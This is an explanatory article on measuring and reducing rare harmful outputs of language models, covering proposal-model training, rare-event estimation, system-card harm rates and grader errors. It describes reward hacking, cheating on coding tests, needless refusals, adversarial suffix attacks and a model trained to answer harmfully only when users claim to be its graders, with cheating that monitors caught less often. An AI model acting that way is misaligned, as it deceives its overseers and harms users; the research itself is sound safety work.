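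Ordinary training, with PPO or a simpler policy-gradient method, lowered that probability quickly at first and then made little further progress. With RePULSe, the probability kept falling and ended much lower, while the average reward was nearly the same for all methods. The paper plots the probabilities but doesn't state their final values. The policy also ended up writing phrases such as "member member", which scored well with the classifier but made no sense. This run had no KL penalty to prevent that.

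The other two experiments used 20,000 training prompts, some adversarial and some ordinary.

| | First setting | Second setting |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | SmolLM-135M-Instruct | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
| Longest response | 20 tokens | 100 tokens |
| Usual range of rewards | −7 to 7 | −10 to 10 |
| Reward that counts as bad | Below −5 | Below −7 |
| KL coefficient | 0.2 | 2 |
| Held-out test prompts | 10,000, with 5 responses each | 2,500, with 4 responses each |
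| Training runs (seeds) for each result | 10 | 5 |

RePULSe has to sample from two models, so each step takes roughly twice as much compute. For a fair comparison, Zhao and colleagues gave every method the same total number of samples, which left RePULSe with half as many policy updates. They compared the methods on the trade-off between average reward, after subtracting the KL penalty, and the share of bad responses. RePULSe gave a better trade-off in the second setting, but in the first it did so only where bad responses were already rare. A version that drew its bad responses from the policy instead of a proposal model did worse, so the learned search seems to matter.

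This is decent evidence that the idea works, but only for moderately rare harms. Each run was tested on 50,000 responses in the first setting and 10,000 in the second, which is too few to measure a harm that occurs once in a million responses. The reward model used to train each policy was also used to classify which responses were bad.

RePULSe also seemed to help against adversarial prompts. For each of ten held-out requests, the researchers used an automated attack to add a ten-token suffix to the prompt, then drew 1,000 responses. The attack counted as a success if any response fell below the threshold. It succeeded less often against RePULSe, though ten requests is a small sample.

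### When the search may fail

Zhao and colleagues chose high KL penalties so that training would come close to convergence, where extra policy updates help little. With lower penalties, the ordinary methods were still improving, and RePULSe, with half as many updates, performed much worse than they did. A developer on a limited budget may therefore do better to finish ordinary training first.

The models were also small and their responses short. A larger problem for current models could be that the proposal model starts as a copy of the policy. If the policy almost never gives a bad response, the copy won't either, and four or five samples per prompt give it little to learn from. The smooth target helps somewhat, since it gives more weight to the lowest-reward responses sampled even if none falls below the threshold. An alternative target that contained only responses below the threshold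 gave no signal when none appeared, and performed worse.

The proposal model is itself dangerous. By the end of training, the one based on Llama gave instructions for stealing a car, while the policy refused. If a capable proposal model were stolen or leaked, whoever obtained it would have a model trained to be harmful. Zhao and colleagues reply that someone could already get much the same result by training a model on an ordinary reward with the sign reversed. That's true, but a developer who uses RePULSe has to build such a model and keep it secure.

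### Searching for responses or for prompts

RePULSe searches for bad responses to a given prompt, while *red-teaming* searches for prompts that lead to bad responses. The two can work together, since a proposal model can search for bad responses to the prompts red-teamers find.

For harms that depend on wording, searching for prompts may matter more than searching for rare responses. Angell and colleagues had the language model Grok-3 reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the model under test. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, they estimated that Llama-3.1-8B would respond harmfully about once in 8 million tries to the original wording, but 28% of the time to the worst rewording. Ordinary sampling with that rewording would find the harm in a handful of tries, while a proposal model trained on the original wording would target a response that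 almost nobody sees.

This is the most extreme of 25 rewordings, so it overstates the effect of a typical change. It still shows that a low harm rate on one prompt is weak evidence of a low rate on another. A developer should probably vary the prompts first and use a proposal model for harms that stay rare under every wording.

### What a clean test shows

Testing has the same shortage of examples. Suppose a developer tests n independent responses and finds no harm. If the true harm rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting it equal to 0.05 gives the highest rate that the test can't rule out with 95% confidence:

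p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A clean test of 300 responses only shows that the rate is below about 1%, and one of 3,000 shows that it is below about 0.1%. To bound the rate at one in a million, the developer needs 3 million clean responses.

At that rate, the chance of at least one harmful response in a million queries is still 63%, as calculated earlier, and a service that handles a billion queries a day would produce about 1,000 harmful responses in that time.

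The bound depends on independent responses, test prompts that resemble real ones, and a grader that catches every harmful response. It also covers only the average over prompts, so a developer who takes one response to each of 3,000 prompts learns very little about any single prompt. Safety training adds to the difficulty because, as *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) points out, it pushes undesirable responses into the tail of the distribution, where a test will probably miss them even though they will appear under heavy use.

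### Testing with an unsafe copy

A proposal model can reduce the number of responses that a test needs. Angell and colleagues make one without further training, using a technique called *activation steering*. They run the model on safe and unsafe examples, average its internal activations over each set, and take the difference between the averages. Adding this difference to the activations while the model writes makes it more likely to comply with harmful requests.

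With k responses from this unsafe copy, the estimated harm rate of the original model is

(1/k) Σ [π(yᵢ | x) / q(yᵢ | x)] h(yᵢ)

where h is 1 for a harmful response and 0 for a safe one. Suppose the original model gives one particular harmful response 1 time in 10,000, and the unsafe copy gives it half the time. Each harmful sample then counts as 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. About 250 of 500 samples will be harmful, for an estimate of 0.0001 with a standard error of about 4% of that. With 500 responses from the original model, there's a 95% chance of seeing no harm at all.

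In practice, the many harmful responses have different weights, and a few large weights can dominate the estimate. To limit this, Angell and colleagues keep the copy close to the original by mixing the two models' probabilities, or by letting the unsafe copy write only the first few tokens and the original write the rest. They choose these settings and the strength of the steering automatically, using a tenth of the test requests.

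Their estimates generally matched those from 10,000 ordinary responses with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method also worked for sycophancy and made-up facts, and helped most when the behaviour was rare. It requires access to the model's weights, so an outside tester who can only send queries can't use it. If a model can cause a kind of harm that the steering doesn't bring out, the test would also tend to underestimate the risk.

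The smallest estimates are hard to check. For one request, the method estimated Phi-4's harm rate at 5 in a trillion, but 10,000 harmless responses would show only that the rate is below 0.03%. For another model, the estimate for the same request was exactly zero, although a reworded version had a harm rate of 14%.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a way to score estimates of a rare event's probability when the true probability is known. Comparing the logarithms of the two probabilities gives an infinite error if the estimate is zero. The proposed score stays finite and lets the developer penalise underestimates more than overestimates, which makes sense for safety. The paper also breaks a rare event into more common steps. If one response in ten reaches a first level of severity, one in ten of those reaches a second, and so on through six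 levels, the final level has a probability of one in a million. A developer can then estimate each step's probability from a moderate number of samples.

### Forecasting from a small test to deployment

Even perfect estimates for 1,000 queries leave out the worst query among the next million. Jones and colleagues try to predict it from the way the highest elicitation probabilities grow with the number of queries. Their method takes four steps:

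1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each test query.
2. Convert it to a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that reach it.
4. Extend the line to the much smaller share that matters in deployment.

The straight line follows from extreme-value theory, which describes the largest values in big samples. For a broad class of distributions, the tail takes a form called the Gumbel distribution, so the logarithm of the share of values above a score falls in a nearly straight line as the score rises.

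For example, suppose the top 1 in 100 queries has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the top 1 in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The exponent shrinks in size from 6 to 4, a factor of 1.5, and the method assumes that it shrinks by the same factor with every tenfold increase in queries. The forecast is therefore 10^(−2.67), or 0.2%, for the top 1 in 10,000 and 1.7% for the top 1 in 100,000. A test of 1,000 queries with one response each would probably have found no harmful responses.

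Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to make forecasts for as many as 90,000 queries, or 500,000 for the aggregate risk. The table compares their method with a simpler one that fits a log-normal distribution to all the test queries. An error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

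| Forecast | Average error, extreme-value method | Average error, log-normal method |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a threshold | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

Forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time for those from 900 queries to 90,000. But if the 72% and the average error of 1.7 powers of ten cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by an average of at least 3.5 powers of ten, or a factor of about 3,000. The method underestimated the probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal method, so it erred on the cautious side more often.

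Most of these tests measured the probability that the model would output one fixed sentence of instructions, which is quick to compute but leaves out every other way of giving the same information. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues drew 100 to 500 responses to each query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a keyword anywhere in the response. Their forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.17 on average, and 75% of them were right about whether it would exceed 0.5.

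The forecast requires test queries from the same distribution as real ones. People break this assumption when they adapt their attacks to the model or find new uses for it. The test also has to be large enough for its ten highest scores to lie in the tail. The largest simulated deployment had 500,000 queries, so a forecast for a billion would extrapolate far beyond what Jones and colleagues checked.

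Angell and colleagues make a similar forecast from their estimates. If 1% of test requests have a harm rate above some threshold, the chance that at least one of 100 new requests does is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. They checked this by randomly splitting their 7,725 rewordings into a test set and a deployment set, and the forecasts were accurate. But a random split puts rewordings of the same requests in both sets, so this was easier than forecasting for truly new requests.

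### Harm rates in system cards

AI companies publish some of their test results in *system cards*, the safety reports that accompany new models. Anthropic reports how often a model responds harmlessly to requests that violate its usage policy. The first row of the table comes from Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.1. The second comes from a commentary, *Claude Opus 4.5: Model Card, Alignment and Safety*, and the last two from *Section 8*, a third-party summary of part of the 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview.

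| Model | Harmless responses to violating requests | Other responses per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 98.76% | 124 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99.78% | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 99.2% | about 80 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 97.84% | 216 |

The rates don't fall steadily from one model to the next, but the tests changed too. When testing Mythos Preview, for example, Anthropic added a category for illegal and controlled substances and split or merged others. In July 2026, Anthropic described Claude Opus 5 as comparable to Opus 4.8, with high rates of harmless responses. In September, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.

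The precision of such a rate depends on the sample size. Anthropic gives a margin of ±0.29 percentage points for Opus 4.1. Assuming the responses were independent, this implies about 5,600 responses if the margin is a 95% interval, or about 1,500 if it is one standard error. Even if none of 5,600 responses were harmful, that would only show that the rate of harmful responses is below about 0.05%, or 1 in 1,900.

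The commentary on Opus 4.5 calls this test "saturated", which is fair if the purpose is to compare models. But at a rate of 22 in 10,000, a deployed model would still produce 2,200 undesirable responses per million requests of this kind. These figures don't measure the harm rate in ordinary use, because every request in the test violates the policy.

OpenAI's published comparison has a similar limitation. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that the model responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to challenging requests taken from real use and red-teaming. Hard requests help find failures, but a failure rate measured on them depends on how the company chose them. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI expanded its account of the limits of its alignment tests, adding that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

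Readers could judge these rates better if every card gave the number of prompts, the number of responses per prompt and an upper bound on the harm rate. The same percentage can come from one response to each of 5,000 prompts or from 5,000 responses to one prompt. The first test covers a range of requests, but only the second can reveal a harm that appears once in 1,000 tries at the same request.

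## How grading errors and loopholes are exploited

Every harm rate in those system cards depends on a grader, and so does every reward in training. Graders make mistakes even before training starts. Reward hacking occurs when the policy learns to write more of the responses that the grader overrates, which raises the score without the intended improvement.

One mistaken score can't show whether a policy has learned to exploit its grader. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) defines a hack as a response with a high score from the training grader and a low true score, but an honest mistake also fits that definition. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) instead tracks changes over time, scoring the policy's responses every 20 training steps with both the training grader and a stronger grader from a different model family. A fixed bias in either grader wouldn't change the gap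 between their scores over time, so a widening gap indicates hacking.

Suppose the harm rate falls from 5% to 1% during training when measured by the training grader, but only from 6% to 5.5% when measured by the stronger grader. The initial one-point gap between the graders is ordinary disagreement, but its growth to 4.5 points suggests that most of the apparent progress came from exploiting the training grader.

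In principle, nearly every grader is open to this. As *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) explains, Skalse and colleagues called a pair of rewards hackable if the measured reward ever prefers the truly worse of two policies. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) reports their proof that this can be ruled out only if one of the two rewards is constant. (A measured reward that always ranks policies correctly is an obvious exception.)

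A grader can rank individual responses correctly and still rank policies wrongly. Suppose a good answer is worth 1, an evasive one 0.6 and a dangerous one 0, but the grader scores them 1, 0.4 and 0. A policy that always evades has a true average of 0.6 and a measured average of 0.4. A policy that gives good answers half the time and dangerous ones the other half averages 0.5 on both measures, so the grader scores it higher even though it is worse.

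### Which errors do damage

In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) analysed how wrong scores affect policy-gradient training, using a simplified model with one prompt and exact gradients. In the simplest version, each response has a number that determines its probability through the softmax function. Training changes that number at a rate equal to the response's probability times its advantage, which is how far its score is above the average. A response therefore gains most if it scores above average and is already common.

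| Grader's error | Effect on training |
|---|---|
| A bad response scores higher than the best one | Can cause reward hacking |
| A common bad response gets a middling score | Can stall training around that response |
| A response gets a wrong score that is below the policy's average | Usually little, unless it is the best response |
| A very rare response gets a wrong score | Little, in a run of limited length |
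| A common mediocre response gets a very low score | Can speed up training |

The stall in the second row could explain some needless refusals. Suppose a policy refuses 60% of the time, gives a dangerous answer 38% of the time and gives a safe, helpful answer 2% of the time. The grader scores these 0.5, 0 and 1, for an average of 0.32. The refusal's logit rises at a rate of 0.6 × 0.18 = 0.108, and the helpful answer's at 0.02 × 0.68 = 0.014. Although the helpful answer has the highest reward, its probability falls at first because the refusal's logit rises much faster.

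Shang and colleagues prove that such a stall can last arbitrarily long if the best response is rare enough at the start. In their simulations, the best response scored 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and the rest −1, and the policy settled on the mediocre one for a long time. When they scored the mediocre response −1 as well, the policy moved directly to the best one. A safety developer can't simply copy this fix, because if a refusal scores as low as a dangerous answer, training no longer favors the refusal. Fine-tuning on safe, helpful answers first should help, since the stall depends on how rare those answers are at the start.

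The researchers also trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO to follow two formatting instructions together. When one instruction was much easier for the starting model, half credit for each could teach it only the easy one, but it could learn both if it was rewarded only for following both. In other cases, partial credit worked and the all-or-nothing reward failed, as it did in the coding experiment by Bagirov and colleagues. Which reward works better depends on what the starting model can already do.

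The guarantee in the fourth row of the table offers limited reassurance about rare harms. A wrong score for a one-in-a-million response barely changes the average reward, but that response may be the one the developer most wants to remove. The guarantee also weakens with longer training, because it applies only to responses below a probability threshold that shrinks exponentially with training time.

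These effects make it hard to choose a grader by its accuracy. Shang and colleagues trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models as the grader, and used another reward model as a stand-in for the true reward. Ranking accuracy poorly predicted which grader would produce the best policy. A measure that ignored mistakes on responses scored below the policy's average was usually a better predictor, but its correlation with the true improvement was still under 0.4.

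### How false alarms add up

A small error rate on single responses can cause large errors in a group's score. Suppose a grader wrongly flags 2% of safe responses, and a group scores zero if it contains any flagged response. A group of 16 safe responses then scores zero 28% of the time (1 − 0.98¹⁶), and a group of 64 does so 73% of the time. These false flags can also hide real harm, because a harmful response can lower the group's score only if the grader passes all the others. If the others are safe, that happens 74% of the time in a group of 16 and 28% of the time in a group of 64.

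Scoring the share of flagged responses avoids this masking, but a perfectly safe policy would still have 2% of its responses flagged and fail a limit of 0.1%. Training can then meet the limit only by teaching the policy to avoid whatever triggers the grader.

False alarms make up a larger share of flagged responses when harm is rarer. Suppose 0.1% of responses are harmful, and the grader flags 90% of the harmful responses and 2% of the safe ones. Out of 100,000 responses, it flags 90 harmful ones and 1,998 safe ones, so only about 4% of the flagged responses are harmful. Training on the worst 2% would use almost entirely false alarms. If those have something in common, such as a mention of drug doses, the policy mostly learns to avoid a harmless subject. A fixed penalty for each flagged response has the same problem.

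In testing, a developer who knows the grader's error rates can correct for them:

true harm rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

The estimated harm rate here is (0.02088 − 0.02)/(0.9 − 0.02), or 0.1%. If the false-alarm rate were 1.9% instead of 2%, the same test results would give an estimate of 0.21%, more than twice as high.

### Loopholes in different rewards

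Under instance-level rewards, a policy can often avoid penalties by refusing or hedging. The clearest measured case of refusal is the first model that Mu and colleagues trained on human rankings, which refused every harmless request in the evaluation. Training could also encourage hedging, though this is a prediction from the objective rather than a measured result. An answer that says a dose "may be safe for some people" is hard to mark as wrong, so it may get a middling score, and training may make such answers more frequent if they are already common.

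Limits on average harm allow safety compensation, and a reward for matching a target mix can favour dropping rare answers. Rewards for variety can favour policies that are wrong more often. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues, 2026) shows this for a reward that multiplies correctness by diversity. Suppose answers A and B are right and C is wrong, and each response's reward is its correctness (1 or 0) multiplied by the chance that another response from the same policy differs from it. A policy that gives A 90% of the time and B 10% scores 0.18 on average. A policy that gives A half the time and C half the time scores 0.25, although half its answers are wrong. The highest-scoring policy splits evenly between A and B, but training may stop before reaching it. In the experiments by Zhou and colleagues, an overly large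 novelty bonus cut accuracy by more than half.

Variety can also be superficial. Under the polychromic objective, four correct answers that use the same strategy score 1 × 1/4. If rewording them makes the grader count four strategies, the score rises to 1 without any new content. This follows from the objective and isn't an experimental finding.

Selecting the highest-scoring of many responses is especially risky because it also selects for mistakenly high scores. If one response in 1,000 is bad but outscores every good response, a bad response will be selected 0.8% of the time from 8 responses and 40% of the time from 512. Yu, Wu and Block (2026) measured this effect in *From Curiosity to Caution*, using Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The model wrote up to 512 answers to each problem, and a reward model chose one. Accuracy peaked at 79.3% with fewer answers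 and fell to 71.5% with 512. In one example, the reward model gave its highest score among 1,000 answers to a long step-by-step solution that was wrong.

The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes a proof that this rise and fall is often unavoidable when an imperfect reward is used to select the response.

### Distrusting unfamiliar responses

Yu and colleagues propose lowering the scores of unusual responses, on which a reward model is least reliable. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal activations for the policy's typical responses. The network predicts poorly on unusual responses, so they subtract a multiple of its prediction error from the reward. This is a form of *pessimism*, the principle of assuming the worst where an estimate is uncertain.

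| How the answer is chosen | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, at the best number of answers | 79.3% | 11.5% | 17.3% |
| Reward model, 512 answers | 71.5% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Reward model with the penalty, 512 answers | 81.1% | 10.1% | 11.0% |
| Penalty alone, 512 answers | 80.3% | 11.9% | 22.1% |

The penalty helped on all three datasets, although the researchers trained the network only on GSM8K. On the two harder datasets, it limited the damage from a bad reward model, but ignoring the reward model and choosing the most familiar answer worked best.

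The researchers expect the method to work for safety, but they tested it only for choosing answers to reasoning problems. It should help when the grader overrates a rare dangerous response. It wouldn't catch harmful responses that the policy produces often, because they would look familiar, and it would also mark down unusual safe answers. If the method is used in training and an overrated response becomes common, a network retrained on the policy's new responses would stop treating that response as unusual.

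### Combining graders

A developer can also average the scores of several graders. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove that this brings the best policy's true reward closer to what it would be with a perfect grader. The shortfall shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of graders, so cutting it to a tenth takes about 100 times as many graders.

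The proof assumes that the graders' errors average out to zero, and the researchers leave shared bias to future work. This is a serious limitation because graders trained on the same rankings probably share many mistakes. For example, if they all wrongly flag drug doses, averaging their scores won't correct the mistake.

Grader errors matter more when the KL penalty is weak. At the optimum, overrating a response by e multiplies its odds relative to a correctly scored response by exp(e/β), where β is the KL coefficient. An error of 0.1 multiplies the odds by 1.1 when β is 1, and by 12 when β is 0.04.

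For rare harms, requiring graders to agree may help more than averaging their scores. Suppose two graders make independent errors, and each has the 2% false-alarm rate and 90% catch rate from the earlier example. Both would flag a given safe response 0.04% of the time and a given harmful one 81% of the time. About two-thirds of the responses flagged by both would then be harmful, compared with 4% of those flagged by one grader. If the graders always made the same mistakes, the share would stay at 4%.

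### Treating the reward as uncertain

GX-Chen and colleagues handle disagreement between graders differently. Their method, Randomized Objectives, Set Actions (ROSA), gives each possible grader a probability of being right. The policy writes a set of responses, and ROSA computes the set's reward by taking each grader's highest score for any response and averaging these scores, weighted by the graders' probabilities. This outcome-level reward encourages the policy to satisfy each grader with at least one response in the set.

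ROSA was tested by training Gemma 2B, a 2-billion-parameter model, on maths problems with eight judges per problem. Either six, three or one of the judges had the right answer, and the algorithm wasn't told which ones. ROSA was more robust to the wrong judges than ordinary training. It also beat two pessimistic ways of combining the judges' scores: taking the lowest, and subtracting the standard deviation from the mean.

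This incentive is promising for maths, where one right answer in a set can be enough, but dangerous for safety. Suppose one grader approves only safe answers and has a 90% chance of being right, while another approves only harmful answers and has a 10% chance. By the paper's formula, the best policy gives the harmful answer 10% of the time when it writes sets of two, and 42% of the time when it writes sets of eight. In a larger set, the policy can include a harmful answer to satisfy the second grader with less risk of leaving out a safe one. If each grader contributed its lowest score instead, the best policy in this example would always give the safe answer, though that version would need its own tests.

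### Keeping a grader out of training

None of these methods shows whether hacking is still happening, so a developer also needs a grader that isn't used in training. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a panel of stronger models for this. The panel and the training grader score the same responses against the same written criteria, so any difference in their scores comes from how each applies the criteria. The panel models agree with human graders about as well as human graders agree with each other, but they still make mistakes.

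A held-out grader can't reveal a blind spot it shares with the training grader, or a flaw in the criteria. It also stops being independent if the developer repeatedly picks the training run it scores highest. A developer can test a detection method by planting known biases in a grader and checking whether the method finds the resulting hacking. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) provides a testbed for this.

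### When training rewards breaking the rules

If these defences fail, training may reward harmful behaviour for many steps. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (November 2026) reported how this affects a model that has already learned rules against such behaviour. They started with gpt-oss-20b, a reasoning model from OpenAI, and trained copies of it to follow a written constitution whose rules included avoiding harm and never gaming an evaluation. They then used reinforcement learning to reward both the original model and the copies for breaking one of those rules.

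In the first experiment, the reward favoured full answers to harmful requests rewritten as maths problems and penalised answers to the same requests in plain wording. On new requests in the maths form, the original model's rate of seriously harmful responses rose from 8% to 82% in 60 steps. The copies reached 60% by step 60 and had nearly caught up by step 120. Rewarding adherence to the constitution on some of the other prompts slowed the change, but the copies still reached 65%. A copy trained without the rule against harm changed about as slowly as the others, so the rule doesn't explain the delay.

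The second experiment used coding tasks that the model could pass by cheating. On separate tasks that it could pass only by cheating, the original model's cheating rate rose from 3% to 38%. The copies learned to cheat too, and mixing in questions about the constitution didn't reduce the cheating.

The effects spread unevenly. After the first experiment, the original model also gave more harmful answers to requests rewritten as code, but hardly any more to requests written plainly or as stories. All the models took harmful actions more often in a separate test of AI agents, though extreme misalignment stayed near zero. After learning to cheat on code, the copies still cheated about half as often as the original on short written tasks, so some effect of the earlier training persisted.

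In the first experiment, the copies also reasoned that the rules didn't apply before giving 92% of their harmful answers, compared with 34% for the original model. One copy described an improvised knife as "just a small weapon". A monitor that reads the reasoning could look for such arguments. But after the coding experiment, monitors caught a smaller share of the copies' cheating than of the original model's on one of the two benchmarks.

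Khursheed and colleagues suggest that such rewards could contribute to incidents like the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, but their experiments don't test that. They used one fairly small model and rewarded the bad behaviour deliberately and often, with the maths wording in half of each training batch. An accidental loophole might have a weaker effect.

In another run, they rewarded the original model for harmful answers only when the user first claimed to be one of its graders. By the end of training, it gave harmful answers to 96% of harmful requests with that claim and to fewer than 1% of those without it. A safety test that used only requests without the claim would have missed nearly all of the harm.
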